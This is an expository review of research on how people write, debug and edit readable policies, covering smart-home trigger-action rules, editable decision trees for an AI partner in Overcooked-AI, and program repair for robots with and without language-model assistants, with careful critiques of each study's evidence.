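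Residents write the rules in these systems or copy them from other people, rather than having an algorithm learn them, and the software executes them exactly as written. Together, the rules still determine what a home does in each situation, so they form a readable policy, which residents correct by editing. Unlike a rule list, this policy has no order of priority, so every rule fires when its trigger occurs and its condition holds, regardless of the other rules.

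Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bug in such rules, involving control logic, timing, or users' wrong expectations of the system. They showed 153 people online a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, a bug made it harder for participants to predict what the rules would do. Reading the rules before switching them on is therefore a weak safeguard against bugs.

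Loops are a typical fault of control logic. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a heater that warms a room until the heat triggers another rule, which opens the window. Cold air comes in and the heater starts again, so the house wastes energy all day even though each rule is reasonable by itself.

A timing fault can depend on a single coincidence. *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019) gives the example of one rule that turns a switch on when there is motion and another that turns it off every day at midnight. If somebody walks past at midnight, both rules fire, and the switch unpredictably ends up on or off. A resident could live with these rules for months before the two coincided.

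Other timing faults are permanent but silent. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Home Assistant user who wanted lights only at night and wrote the condition "after sunset and before sunrise", which a person would take to mean the night. But Home Assistant evaluates both halves within a single calendar day. "After sunset" runs from sunset to midnight and "before sunrise" from midnight to sunrise, so the two are never true together and the rule never acts.

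People often misjudge what a rule will do because they confuse a moment with a lasting state. The trigger "IF brightness goes below level 3" fires only at the moment when the reading drops past 3. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), several participants believed that it applied for as long as the room stayed dark. The confusion comes partly from how rules are worded. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023) reports a study in which 11 Italian speakers who had never programmed phrased rules for 24 everyday scenarios and explained their choices aloud. "As soon as" clearly suggested a moment and "while" a lasting state, but "if" and "when", which most services use, could suggest either. The study is too small to show how common the confusion is, but it suggests that using "as soon as" and "while" in rules could reduce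 it.

People also leave things out of the rules they write. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems* that a rule usually captures only a fragment of what its author wants. Someone who writes "above 24°C, turn on the cooling" probably wants the room to stay between 18 and 24 degrees and hasn't thought about the lower limit. The paper is mainly about software that fills such gaps, and it doesn't measure how many rules have them. If the goal was never written down, a person who changes the rule later, perhaps another member of the household, can't see what the change might break.

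### Sensible rules, unwanted chains

Rules interact when one rule's action triggers another. Hsu and colleagues looked for such chains among the rules that IFTTT users had published. One rule turned incoming emails into calendar events, and another sent a recurring payment whenever a calendar event had a certain format. Anyone who used both would have let strangers collect money from them by email.

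Hsu and colleagues also examined the roughly 70 rules of a real house with 85 devices. When a family member arrived, the house switched to "home" mode. In that mode, another rule disarmed the security cameras, and a third, which sounded a siren if a door opened, no longer applied. The residents presumably wanted all of this, but it made both the cameras and the siren depend on the presence sensor, a dependence that appears in none of the rules. An attacker who fooled that sensor would disable both, and so would a malfunction.

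Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs that might interact, and a 71st rule would add 70 more. These counts exclude chains of three or four rules. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the interactions in this house were too complex to work out by hand.

Hsu and colleagues studied whether people would adopt rules that form dangerous chains. They asked 79 people with experience of IFTTT to rate their willingness to use various rules from 1 to 5. For the four chains they had found among published rules, between 46% and 79% of participants gave a score of 3 or more. To represent households, they then formed every possible group of three participants and counted a rule as acceptable to a group if at least one member had given it 3 or more. By this measure, 78% of the groups would accept all 17 rules chosen because they could form chains, compared with 91% for 17 ordinary rules.

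These figures probably overstate willingness, because a score of 3 is the middle of the scale and "willing" therefore includes people who were indifferent. The groups were not families, and someone who says they would use a rule may not install it. Participants also liked the chain-forming rules significantly less than the ordinary ones. Still, the survey shows that the rules in a chain don't look alarming one at a time, and that a household collects more of them than any one person would.

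Some rules can trigger each other through physical conditions in the room, even if they share no device or setting. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humidifier that makes the air damp enough to start a dehumidifier. The researchers' software analysed the descriptions of 60 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings system and found 99 possible interactions through shared conditions such as temperature, humidity and light. It relied on GPT-4 to identify which conditions each device affects. GPT-4 identified main effects well but often missed secondary ones, such as the noise an air conditioner makes and the way it dries the air as well as cooling it. A resident who edits a rule is likely to miss the same kinds of effects.

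Marghalani and colleagues describe a worse case. A robot vacuum cleans the flat every day. A hallway motion sensor marks somebody as present when it detects movement, and during the day the front door unlocks when somebody is present. One day the vacuum crosses the hallway while everyone is out, and the door unlocks. A resident could cause this with a trivial edit, such as moving the cleaning from the evening to the late morning. The edited rule would do exactly what the resident intended, and nothing in its text would relate to the lock.

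The missing fact is that the vacuum in the flat can set off the sensor. Marghalani and colleagues tested how much such facts matter. They gave 203 rules to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, and asked it to find the 88 that conflicted with another rule. It found 42 from the text of the rules alone, and 70 when it also had a map of the devices and their physical effects. So capable readers can miss about half the conflicts when the rules leave out facts they need.

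### How common the problems are

Marghalani and colleagues simulated a building of 70 flats with an average of fewer than three rules per flat. In their test, 43% of the rules were in conflict, and 39 flats had at least one conflict. The researchers took rules from public collections and manuals, adapted some of them and assigned them to imaginary households, so these proportions reflect their choices as well as how people live.

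Anik and colleagues read 190 discussions about automations on the Home Assistant forum from March to August 2022. Of these, 129 (68%) were about automations that didn't work properly, and most of the others asked how to write something new. Together, six tools that check rule files found only 14 of the 129 faults. The tools check for format errors, so they can miss a faulty condition like "after sunset and before sunrise", which is correctly formatted.

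The 68% is a share of requests for help, so it is a poor measure of how often automations fail, because people with working rules have no reason to post. The researchers also left out discussions without an accepted answer, which probably removed some of the hardest problems. The faults they classified lay within single automations, so the study doesn't measure how often separate rules interact.

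Newer publications haven't filled this gap. The journal version of the study, *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2025), uses the same discussions from 2022. It also calls the users "programmers" instead of end users, and people who write rule files and post them on a forum may be more technical than the average resident. Hsu and colleagues found chains in a real house, but one house can't show how often they occur in homes generally.

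### Repairing home rules by hand

A side effect matters less if people can find and fix it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated house with 162 devices. Each of five tasks came with rules that were almost right, such as rules that kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Ten participants, some of whom had programmed before, had to experience the fault and then repair the rules by hand. In four of the tasks, at most two of the ten found a completely correct solution. Five found one in the easiest task, which only required changing the time in one rule. Two other groups, whose software suggested repairs, generally did better.

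The most common obstacle was the logic of a single rule, which came up in 21 of the 50 sessions. None of those 21 ended in a correct repair. Some participants wanted a rule to also fire at 10pm, so they added "WHILE the clock is 10pm". But a WHILE clause restricts a rule, so the rule could now fire only if its original trigger occurred at 10pm, which almost never happened.

In seven sessions, participants assumed that rules were connected when they weren't. One task had a rule that opened the blind when the light fell below a certain level. To keep the blind closed at night, some participants left this rule unchanged and added another that closed the blind at 10pm. They expected the new rule to cancel the old one from then on, but it acted only once, so the blind opened again if the light dropped later. Others thought that a WHILE clause in one rule would limit all the rules, or that the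 rules ran in the order listed.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants with programming experience did somewhat better overall, although the difference could be due to chance. But experience also hindered some participants in a task about a garage door. Seven people gave up because they insisted on using a loop, which trigger-action rules don't allow, and six of them had programmed before. They needed only one rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything.

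A learned decision tree would avoid some of these difficulties. Each situation leads to exactly one leaf, so a tree can't turn a heater on and off at the same moment. Contradictions of that kind accounted for 38 of the 88 conflicting rules in the simulated building. But one action could still change the environment in a way that triggers another. A tree that controlled both a heater and a window could fall into the same wasteful loop over successive decisions.

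People might also misread a tree differently from a set of home rules. The participants who thought that a condition on one rule would limit all the others were wrong about the house, but they would have been right about a test at the top of a tree. Somebody used to home rules could easily make the reverse mistake and assume that adding such a test changes only one part of the policy. Residents can also usually ask why a rule exists, because somebody in the household chose it for a reason. The editor of a learned policy cannot, because nobody decided, for example, that the cold-weather branch of the heating tree should ignore open windows.

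## Do people get a better partner by editing its decision tree?

No person wrote a learned policy, so users can't ask its author what an edit will do and largely find out by trying it. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) observed people doing this in Overcooked-AI, a soup-making game in which a small decision tree controlled one of the two cooks. After each game, some participants could edit their partner's tree and then play with the edited version.

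The researchers wanted to give people a way to correct a partner that doesn't cooperate. They tested an AI that another team had trained with simulated, human-like partners, in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. The human player passed ingredients across the counter, which saves both cooks a lot of walking. The AI couldn't respond to this and stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the pair scored 0. When the player gave up and copied the AI's habit of carrying everything around the kitchen alone, the pair scored 40. This was a demonstration with one AI, so it can't show how common the problem is.

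### Five groups and two kitchens

The study had 50 participants aged 18 to 32, most of them engineering students. The researchers assigned ten people at random to each of five groups:

| Group | Partner | After each game |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person changes the tree and views the result |
| Retraining | Tree | The AI retrains its tree for five minutes and the person views the result |
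| Tree shown | Tree that never changes | The person views the tree |
| Tree hidden | The same unchanging tree | The person sees a pause screen |
| Neural network | Network that never changes | The person sees a pause screen |

In each kitchen, the first four groups began with the same tree. For the retraining group, software fitted a model to the person's recent moves and then trained the tree to play well with that model. The neural network had trained with 96 simulated cooks of varying skill, about a third of whom acted at random.

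People in the editing group could change the tree's tests, actions and probabilities, and could make the tree up to four tests deep. The tests used the 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen. The trees started with only two or three leaves, and people had as much time as they wanted to edit them.

In one kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass each other onions and dishes. Each soup they deliver earns 60 points, and intermediate steps earn a few more. The other kitchen is larger, and either cook can work alone. There, a soup with both onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with a single ingredient earns 30, which gives the cooks a reason to share ingredients across the counter.

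Each game lasted 200 time steps. The researchers changed the original game so that both cooks moved at the same time, because the AI's speed could otherwise have dominated the score. Everyone played four games in each kitchen, and the researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the fourth. An editor therefore had three chances to improve the partner before that game.

### Where cooperation was optional

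The main analysis compared each person's best score from the four games. In the table, "no clear difference" means that Paleja and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference, so chance could explain any gap.

| Comparison of best scores | Cooperation forced | Cooperation optional |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and tree shown | No clear difference | Editing higher |
| Editing and tree hidden | No clear difference | Editing higher |
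| Editing and retraining | No clear difference | Editing higher |
| Editing and neural network | Network higher | No clear difference |
| Tree shown and tree hidden | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the optional kitchen, the editing group also improved significantly between the first game and the fourth, as did the retraining group, but the other three groups did not. Editors rated the teamwork as more fluent than the retraining and hidden-tree groups did, and they viewed the AI more positively. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the neural-network group.

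This is the best evidence in the study that people can improve a learned policy by editing it, but it is weaker than the table suggests. A person's best score ignores their other three games, including any in which their edits made the partner worse. The fourth game is a better test of the partner people ended up with. In that game, the editing group significantly outscored only the group that saw the tree but didn't edit it. It did not significantly outscore the group that played with the same unchanged tree without seeing it.

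The improvement over the four games is also hard to attribute to editing. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis with an earlier account of the experiment, Paleja (2023) found no significant difference in how much the five groups improved in either kitchen. One group's improvement can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two improve by similar amounts.

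Editors in this kitchen also started with a poor partner. In training, the tree averaged 171 points, while two simple scripted cooks who worked separately scored 306. According to the thesis, participants who saw a tree most commonly described the AI in this kitchen as "unintelligent". In the forced kitchen, where the tree had come closer to the neural network's score in training, the most common words were "helpful" and "predictable". A weak policy has more room for improvement, so an edit made without much understanding is more likely to help. But the kitchens also differed in size, scoring and the need to cooperate, so the study can't show whether this explains the difference between them.

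### Where cooperation was forced

In the forced kitchen, the editing group's average score dropped after the first game, the only one they had to play with the original tree. The score began to recover by the fourth game, but no group improved significantly over the four games. The thesis had reported a significant improvement for the neural-network group. The final paper uses a stricter significance threshold because it tests five groups, which may be why that improvement is no longer significant.

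Paleja and colleagues explain the dip with a 1965 model of human teams by the psychologist Bruce Tuckman, in which performance falls while members work out their roles and rises once they have settled them. The early edits could also have made the partner worse, with later edits repairing some of the damage. The researchers describe the dip only for the editing group. This fits the second explanation better, because a new team with an unchanged partner would also have roles to work out. But they analysed scores and questionnaires, not the edits themselves, so neither explanation has been tested.

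Scores also varied widely among editors, which the averages don't show. In the third and fourth games, several editors scored higher than anyone in the neural-network group. But the editing group as a whole ranked well below the neural-network group, so other editors must have done much worse.

The reported p-values also suggest that people who could edit the tree ranked lower, on average, than people who played with the original version and never saw it. The researchers' test ranks all 50 people by their best score and compares the groups' average ranks. The groups are all the same size, so a smaller p-value means a larger gap in average rank. In the comparison with the neural-network group, the p-value was below 0.001 for the editing group but only below 0.05 for the hidden-tree group. The gap between the editing and hidden-tree groups was not significant, and with ten people in each, it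 may only reflect who happened to be in which group.

Participants' descriptions of the AI suggest the same thing. The thesis sorts the words they used into positive, neutral and negative. In the forced kitchen, 41% of the editors' words were negative, compared with 17% in the hidden-tree group and 6% in the group that saw the tree. However, the questionnaires for this kitchen showed no significant differences between the groups.

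A bad edit probably does more harm in this kitchen, because the barrier stops the person from taking over the AI's half of the work. In the optional kitchen, a person with a useless partner can still cook single-ingredient soups alone.

Such a small tree also makes it hard to change only a little. Suppose the AI is on the side of the barrier with the onions and dishes, and follows this invented tree:

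```
Soup ready?
  yes → fetch a dish 90%, fetch an onion 10%
  no  → fetch an onion 90%, fetch a dish 10%
```

The player often has to wait for a dish when a soup is done, so they change the second leaf to 50% onions and 50% dishes, thinking of the time when the soup is cooking. But that leaf also applies when the pot is empty or half full, so the AI now brings onions much less often when the player needs them most. To avoid this, the player would have to add another test, such as "soup cooking?", and change the probabilities only below it. The editor allowed this, but a person would first have to notice that one leaf covered three situations.

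### How far everyone fell short

In the optional kitchen, no group of participants came near the 408 points scored by the researchers' hand-written strategy, in which two cooks share ingredients and make mixed soups. Even people who played with the neural network did not score much above the 306 points that the scripted cooks earned by working separately.

The script shows how much the pairs could have gained from cooperation, but it isn't a fair target for a person with an AI partner, because both of its cooks follow the same plan from the first step and never hesitate. No participant played with a scripted cook, so nobody knows what a person would score with one. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) found that people in a herding task did about equally well with partners that followed hand-written rules and partners trained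 by reinforcement learning. A script that works well with a copy of itself may therefore have no advantage over a trained AI when it plays with a person.

The editing tool offered some of what a cooperative strategy needs, since the AI could place an ingredient on the counter and its 13 facts covered what was lying there. It is less clear whether a tree of at most 16 leaves could express the whole strategy. People would also have had to think of the strategy, translate it into tests and probabilities, and play their own part in it, with only three chances to revise the tree before the last game.

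### No check on human edits

The retraining group had a safeguard that the editing group lacked. Five minutes of training on a few games may make a policy worse, so software tested each retrained tree in simulated games with the model of the person. If the new tree did worse than the old one, the software kept the old one. People's edits went into the next game without this test. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* describes the safeguard in a footnote and an appendix, although it affects how to read the main results.

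In the forced kitchen, the comparison is unfair to editing because the software didn't reject human edits that did badly in simulation. If it had, the drop after the first game might have been smaller or might not have happened. In the optional kitchen, editing achieved higher best scores than retraining even without this protection, which makes that result more impressive. The two groups also differed in time, since editors had no limit and the AI had five minutes.

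The same safeguard would not have caught every bad edit. It relied on a model of the person built from very little play, and a tree that suits the model might not suit the person. It also checked only the score, so an edit that made the AI deliver more soup but stop responding in some rare situation would have passed. And if someone wanted a partner that was easier to follow, even if it scored a few points less, the software would have rejected an edit that did exactly what they intended.

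Paleja and colleagues suggest that simulation, formal verification or a search for logical inconsistencies could give editors feedback before the next game, but they tested none of these.

They did not measure side effects separately from the score either. An edit can raise the score even if it makes several harmful changes along with a useful one, and you can't tell from a lower score whether the edit failed to fix the intended problem or fixed it and broke something else. An exact count would have been easy in this game, because thirteen yes-or-no facts can combine in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, many of which can never occur. A computer could run the old and new trees on all of them almost instantly and list every one in which the AI's action probabilities differ. To separate the target cases from the side effects, the researchers would also have had to ask each editor, before the edit, which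 situations they wanted to change.

### Who benefited

In the optional kitchen, people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more over the four games and scored higher in the last one. Paleja and colleagues take this as a sign that readable policies may mainly help people with an engineering background, and suggest that others might do better with a plain-language description.

However, the analysis of last-game scores covers all five groups, including 20 people who never saw a tree and so couldn't have used their knowledge of decision trees to read or edit one. Familiarity with decision trees may partly reflect something else, such as technical training or a habit of working out how a system behaves. To show that familiarity makes people better editors, a study would need to find that it matters more in the editing group than in the others, and ten editors are too few for that.

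The thesis adds that extroverts and experienced gamers were better at creating a high-performing partner. The final paper found no significant effect of gaming experience on performance and doesn't mention extroversion.

Participants' usability ratings of the editor varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some rated it above 75, which the researchers count as good, and others below 35, which they count as poor. The researchers conclude that only some users benefited from the interface.

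These were also favourable conditions for editing. All the participants had some college education, and they rated their familiarity with video games at 73 out of 100 on average. Some may well have studied machine learning, so we can't assume they were all non-experts. The trees were small, the 13 facts had clear meanings, and participants got a score for each edit within minutes. A parent with a household robot might wait weeks for a situation that exposes a bad edit. But the parent would have more than an hour or so to learn how the robot's policy works.

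With ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 within-group standard deviations. So editing may still have been better or worse than the neural network in the optional kitchen, where the study found no clear difference, and it may still have helped in the forced kitchen, where the study found no clear benefit.

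### Seeing the tree without changing it

The people who saw the tree and those who didn't had identical partners, and seeing the tree brought no measurable improvement in either kitchen. An earlier experiment in Paleja's thesis helps narrow down why. In its first part, 48 people watched an AI-controlled robot and a human player build a house in the game Minecraft, and answered questions every two minutes. When the robot's decision tree was on the screen, people understood better what the robot was doing and were better at predicting what it would do next, so the tree did give them information they could use.

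But it didn't help people play. In the second part, 30 people built a house with the robot themselves. The 13 less skilled players finished faster when given a short phrase describing what the robot was doing, but not when shown its whole tree. The 17 more skilled players took longer with explanations than without. Participants still rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see its tree, although it was the same robot each time.

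Paleja suggests that reading the tree distracted people from building. This can't explain the kitchen result, because people there looked at the tree between games. Perhaps people learn little from a tree with two or three leaves that they wouldn't notice after a game or two. Or they may have understood the partner but been unable to do anything about its behavior. One participant, whose group the thesis doesn't identify, couldn't get the AI to cooperate and concluded, "so I'll do what it wants me to do".

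Information about an AI partner can help when people can change how they use that partner. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people worked with an AI in a simulated surveillance mission. Some read documentation about the AI first, some trained alongside it first, and some had no preparation. Both kinds of preparation helped people develop sophisticated team strategies sooner. The most useful information was how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. People who read the documentation adopted these strategies fastest, but it also made them cautious, which kept them from getting high scores.

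### Later studies

Since 2024, researchers using Overcooked-AI have mostly tried to train better partners rather than let people edit them. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained an AI to steer a team towards patterns of cooperation that had worked well in training, and tested it with 30 people, who played alongside it two at a time. *NestRL* (2026) compared two trained partners in a study with 25 people. Neither study let people edit a policy, so they can't confirm or overturn the 2024 result.

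A larger study with more varied participants would be feasible. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 online, and each played with six AI partners in about half an hour. An editing study would take longer per person, but it could also recruit online and would no longer depend on engineering students.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes that people discuss a game with a language model afterward instead of editing the tree themselves. The language model could then use the conversation to change the AI's readable policy. People wouldn't need to understand decision trees, but they would depend on the language model to turn their complaint into the right edit. The proposal is still untested.

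## Can people repair a policy written as a program, alone or with an AI's help?

People can change more in a program than in the kitchen trees, including loops and steps that run in a fixed order, so editing one line can do more good or more damage. The experiments with programs differ mainly in how much of the program the person writes, from all of it to none.

### Editing alone

LEAPS searches for programs that earn high rewards for the grid robot Karel, but it sometimes finds one that completes only part of its task. Trivedi and colleagues asked three people who could program, but had never seen Karel's language or the tasks, to improve three such programs by hand. The paper calls them non-experts because they were new to both, and doesn't report whether they had studied machine learning.

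Each person had half an hour per program, including the time to learn the language and work out what the program did. They first tried to improve it with at most five edits, then started again with at most three. Adding, removing or changing one statement counted as one edit. The screen showed Karel running the current program and any errors in the code. It also showed the program's score, the original score and the person's best score so far, so people could try an idea and drop it if it didn't work.

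| Task | Original score | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report an average improvement of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. FourCorner accounts for most of this, because its original score was so low that its gains came to 200% and 268%. If you average the scores before calculating the improvement, the mean rises from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, gains of 61% and 78%.

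In FourCorner, Karel has to put a marker in each corner of the grid. In slightly simplified notation, LEAPS had found this program:

```
turnRight, turnRight, move
turnRight, turnRight, turnRight, ...   (a long run of turns)
putMarker
turnRight, turnRight
```

Karel spins on the spot for a while and then puts down a single marker. One participant's three-edit version keeps most of this and scores 1.0:

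```
turnRight, turnRight, move
turnRight, turnRight, turnRight, ...
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times: move
    putMarker
    turnRight
turnRight
```

The participant saw that one short routine would work for all four corners. The leftover turns determine which way Karel faces when the loop begins, so anyone who deleted one because it looked useless would send Karel in a different direction.

The repair's nine moves also suit only this grid. On a larger grid, they would not reach the next corner, whereas `while frontIsClear: move` would work at any size. LEAPS's own programs for two other tasks kept working on a much larger grid, but the editing scores don't measure whether people's repairs would.

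The averages don't show that at least one repair failed. If each corner is worth a quarter of the score, the average of 0.75 and the reported standard deviation of 0.35 fit only one set of results, in which two people solved FourCorner with three edits and the third person's score stayed at 0.25. The three-edit results also came from people who had just worked on improving the same program with five edits. Someone seeing it for the first time would probably do worse.

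The experiment shows that a programmer can sometimes find and fix a fault in machine-written code within half an hour, but with three participants and no comparison group, it doesn't show how often. These particular tasks no longer need a human editor, because the random search by Carvalho and colleagues later scored 1.00 on all three.

### Sharing the work with an assistant

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the robot rechecks continually as it acts. A "sequence" in such a tree runs its parts in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" tries its parts in order and stops when one succeeds. For example:

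```
Fallback:
    is the green cube in the bowl?
    Sequence:
        grasp the green cube
        put it in the bowl
```

If the cube is already in the bowl, the first line succeeds and the robot does nothing. If somebody takes the cube out, the next check fails and the robot puts it back.

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) describes BETR-GUI, an editor in which a person drags such parts into place while an assistant works on its own version of the tree. The person first describes the goal in ordinary words, and GPT-4 turns the description into conditions, which the person can correct. A planner then works backwards from those conditions to actions that would achieve them. Finally, the assistant tries to improve the tree with genetic programming, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, or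 with Bayesian optimisation, which tunes numbers such as positions. The person can load the assistant's tree, edit it and send it back as a new starting point.

Sixty people tested the editor, most of them engineering or computing students or professional software developers. They rated their familiarity with programming at 3.9 and with behaviour trees at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. They had 15 minutes for each of three simulated tasks: stacking cubes, laying a table and sorting rubbish. Everyone used the full editor for one task, a version without the assistant for another, and a version that lacked one part of the assistant for the third.

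The score rewarded trees that brought objects close to their goals and penalised large trees, failed actions and unnecessary movement. A tree that does nothing scores 0, and the best score any participant achieved is 100.

| Who built the tree | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person without the assistant | 30.2 |
| Person, assistant without the language model | 39.9 |
| Person, assistant without the planner | 43.4 |
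| Person, assistant without genetic programming | 82.0 |
| Person, assistant without Bayesian optimisation | 90.4 |
| Person with the full assistant | 91.1 |
| Full assistant alone, once a person had set the goal | 88.1 |

People scored about 61 points higher with the assistant than without it, but only 3 points higher than the assistant alone. The 3-point difference is statistically significant, and Styrud and colleagues conclude that people still play an important role. The result is better evidence for the assistant than for human editing. People could load the assistant's tree and only their best score counted, so their bad edits did little harm beyond wasting time.

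But the assistant had some human help, because it started from a goal that a participant had set. The comparison therefore leaves out the person's knowledge of what the robot is supposed to achieve, which may be their most useful contribution.

A few people declined to load a suggestion that already solved the task because they thought they could improve on it, and then found no solution of their own. Others had learned to distrust the assistant after using a version of it with a missing part. One wrote, "When AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again."

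BETR-GUI also lets people lock parts of the tree so that the assistant can't alter or remove them. People used locks in only 74 of the 120 sessions that had an assistant, despite pop-up hints to do so. Locks also don't fully protect a part's behavior, because the assistant can still add other parts around it. If the assistant puts a condition that always fails before a locked action in a sequence, the action stays in the tree but never runs.

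The study can't show how well the finished trees would work in unexpected situations. Every object started in the same place each time, because early testers had struggled to build trees for random events in the time available. A tree could therefore earn full marks and still fail if the fork lay somewhere else. Participants were also building new trees, so the only repair they did was correcting the assistant's drafts.

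An assistant can also give advice and leave all the building to the person. In *Robo-Blocks*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 14 people with little or no programming experience. Each wrote a story about a small social robot with help from GPT-4o, which then turned the story into goals and hints. The person assembled the program from ready-made blocks. Eleven people used the hints, but four got stuck on a task because a hint required something the robot couldn't do, such as setting an hourly alarm. Such errors are frustrating but easy to notice, because the necessary block doesn't exist. Mistakes may be harder to notice when a model writes the program itself, because the program can run and still do the wrong thing.

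### Describing the change in words

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, had people teach a simulated racing car without writing any code. The person drives the car with a game controller to provide demonstrations and types instructions, such as to slow down before turns. GPT-5 mini turns the instructions into a short program that calculates the steering, accelerator and brake from the car's speed and heading and the road ahead. For an instruction to stay in the middle of the road, part of the program might be:

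```
steering = a × (sideways offset of the road ahead)
         + b × (angle of the road ahead)
         + c × (current heading of the car)
```

In the paper's example, the language model proposes 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 as starting values for a, b and c. Training then adjusts them until the program's controls match the person's demonstrations as closely as possible. The instructions therefore determine which facts affect the steering, and training on the demonstrations sets how strongly each fact affects it.

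The person watches the car drive, reads a summary of its strategy in English, and adds or removes instructions or demonstrations. They repeat this until they are satisfied. Some people used the summary to make precise changes. One participant read that the car slowed down for sharp corners, which the program marked with a variable called "border". The participant then told the car to accelerate fully if "border" was below 0.4, and the model wrote exactly that test into the program. This is close to editing the code, but the participant didn't need to know the programming language.

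The study compared two groups of 17 people. Of the 34, 29 had little or no experience developing AI. One group used InterPReT, and the other could only give demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. On the track where people had taught the car, the groups' policies did about equally well, with average speeds of 51.5 for InterPReT and 49.6 for demonstrations alone. The InterPReT group did this with 44% less demonstration data.

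Zhu and colleagues then tested the final policies in conditions that differed from the normal run:

| Test | InterPReT's lead in average speed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Awkward starting positions on the old track | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Random disturbance of the controls on the old track | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

InterPReT's lead is statistically significant in all three tests, but the intervals are wide, so the lead could be large or very small. InterPReT probably does better because a short program has few ways to copy a driver's accidental habits, whereas a neural network can pick up almost any pattern in the demonstrations.

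The people's instructions mattered too. Zhu and colleagues reused the InterPReT group's data to train two alternatives: programs that the language model had written without instructions, and neural networks that received features chosen according to the instructions. Both did worse than the programs written from people's instructions, so the advantage came from combining those instructions with a short program.

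Zhu and colleagues excluded one of the 35 people who completed the study from these results. That participant's final policy had an average speed of 7.3, more than three standard deviations from the mean and slower than the 7.7 of a car that only steered left.

The excluded participant may be the most informative one in the study on the question of safety, though excluding an extreme result is common practice when comparing averages. Everyone had to test their car at least four times before they stopped teaching, and they earned a bonus if it drove well, yet this person handed in a policy that was worse than ignoring the road. The paper doesn't report which group the person was in, so the exclusion could have favoured either method.

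*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) used no demonstrations. Twelve people with little or no experience of programming or robotics typed requests to a simulated care robot. One language model writes a list of robot actions, and a second judges whether the list would do what the person asked. If not, it sends criticism back to the first model, for up to five rounds. Ordinary software then checks that every action exists and has valid settings. Participants also used a version that had the same interface but only the first model.

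| Task | First model only: successes | Requests needed | SkillComposer: successes | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects | 6 of 12 | 5.8 | 11 of 12 | 1.9 |
| Preparing a meal | 11 of 12 | 8.2 | 11 of 12 | 3.2 |
| Feeding a person | 9 of 12 | 6.6 | 8 of 12 | 3.5 |

People needed far fewer requests with SkillComposer, and 11 of the 12 preferred it. But it did not improve their success at feeding, the task in which a mistake is most likely to hurt somebody. Feeding often required small corrections at the end, and the checking made each correction slower.

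When nobody is there to correct the robot, it carries out requests much more often with the second model's help. In separate tests without participants, the first model carried out 2% of multi-step feeding requests on its own and 98% when the second model checked its work.

Most requests to SkillComposer move the robot once, so a person corrects a mistake by asking for another movement. The correction doesn't change how the robot behaves later. But the system does save sequences of actions that recur in accepted programs. These become named skills, such as handing an object to the user, that later programs can reuse. The system rebuilds this set of skills after every accepted request.

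As a result, the same words could produce a different program next week even though the user never asked for a change. In tests with requests about position, such as moving a banana to the left of a can, the system succeeded 76% of the time with the checker alone and 40% when it could also use saved skills. Results varied so much between runs that this drop may be due to chance. Woods and Seifi didn't test whether learning a new skill changes how the robot carries out older requests.

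### Gaps that the model fills

Someone who delegates an edit to a language model doesn't need to know the syntax or where in the program the change belongs, but the model then makes decisions that the person never expressed.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot asks a model to keep it quiet while the baby sleeps. A good model might put the new test below the battery check, as in Edit B, even if the owner hadn't thought to ask for that. But the model also has to interpret "quiet". If the robot beeps when it docks, a model that takes the request literally could stop the robot from charging during naps.

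In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately vague instructions for a humanoid robot that greets visitors. For example, the robot should never go "too far" from its post and should go to its charger when the battery is "low". The model had to choose the distance and battery level itself. The robot worked, and the researchers considered the model's choices reasonable, but they didn't ask any users about them.

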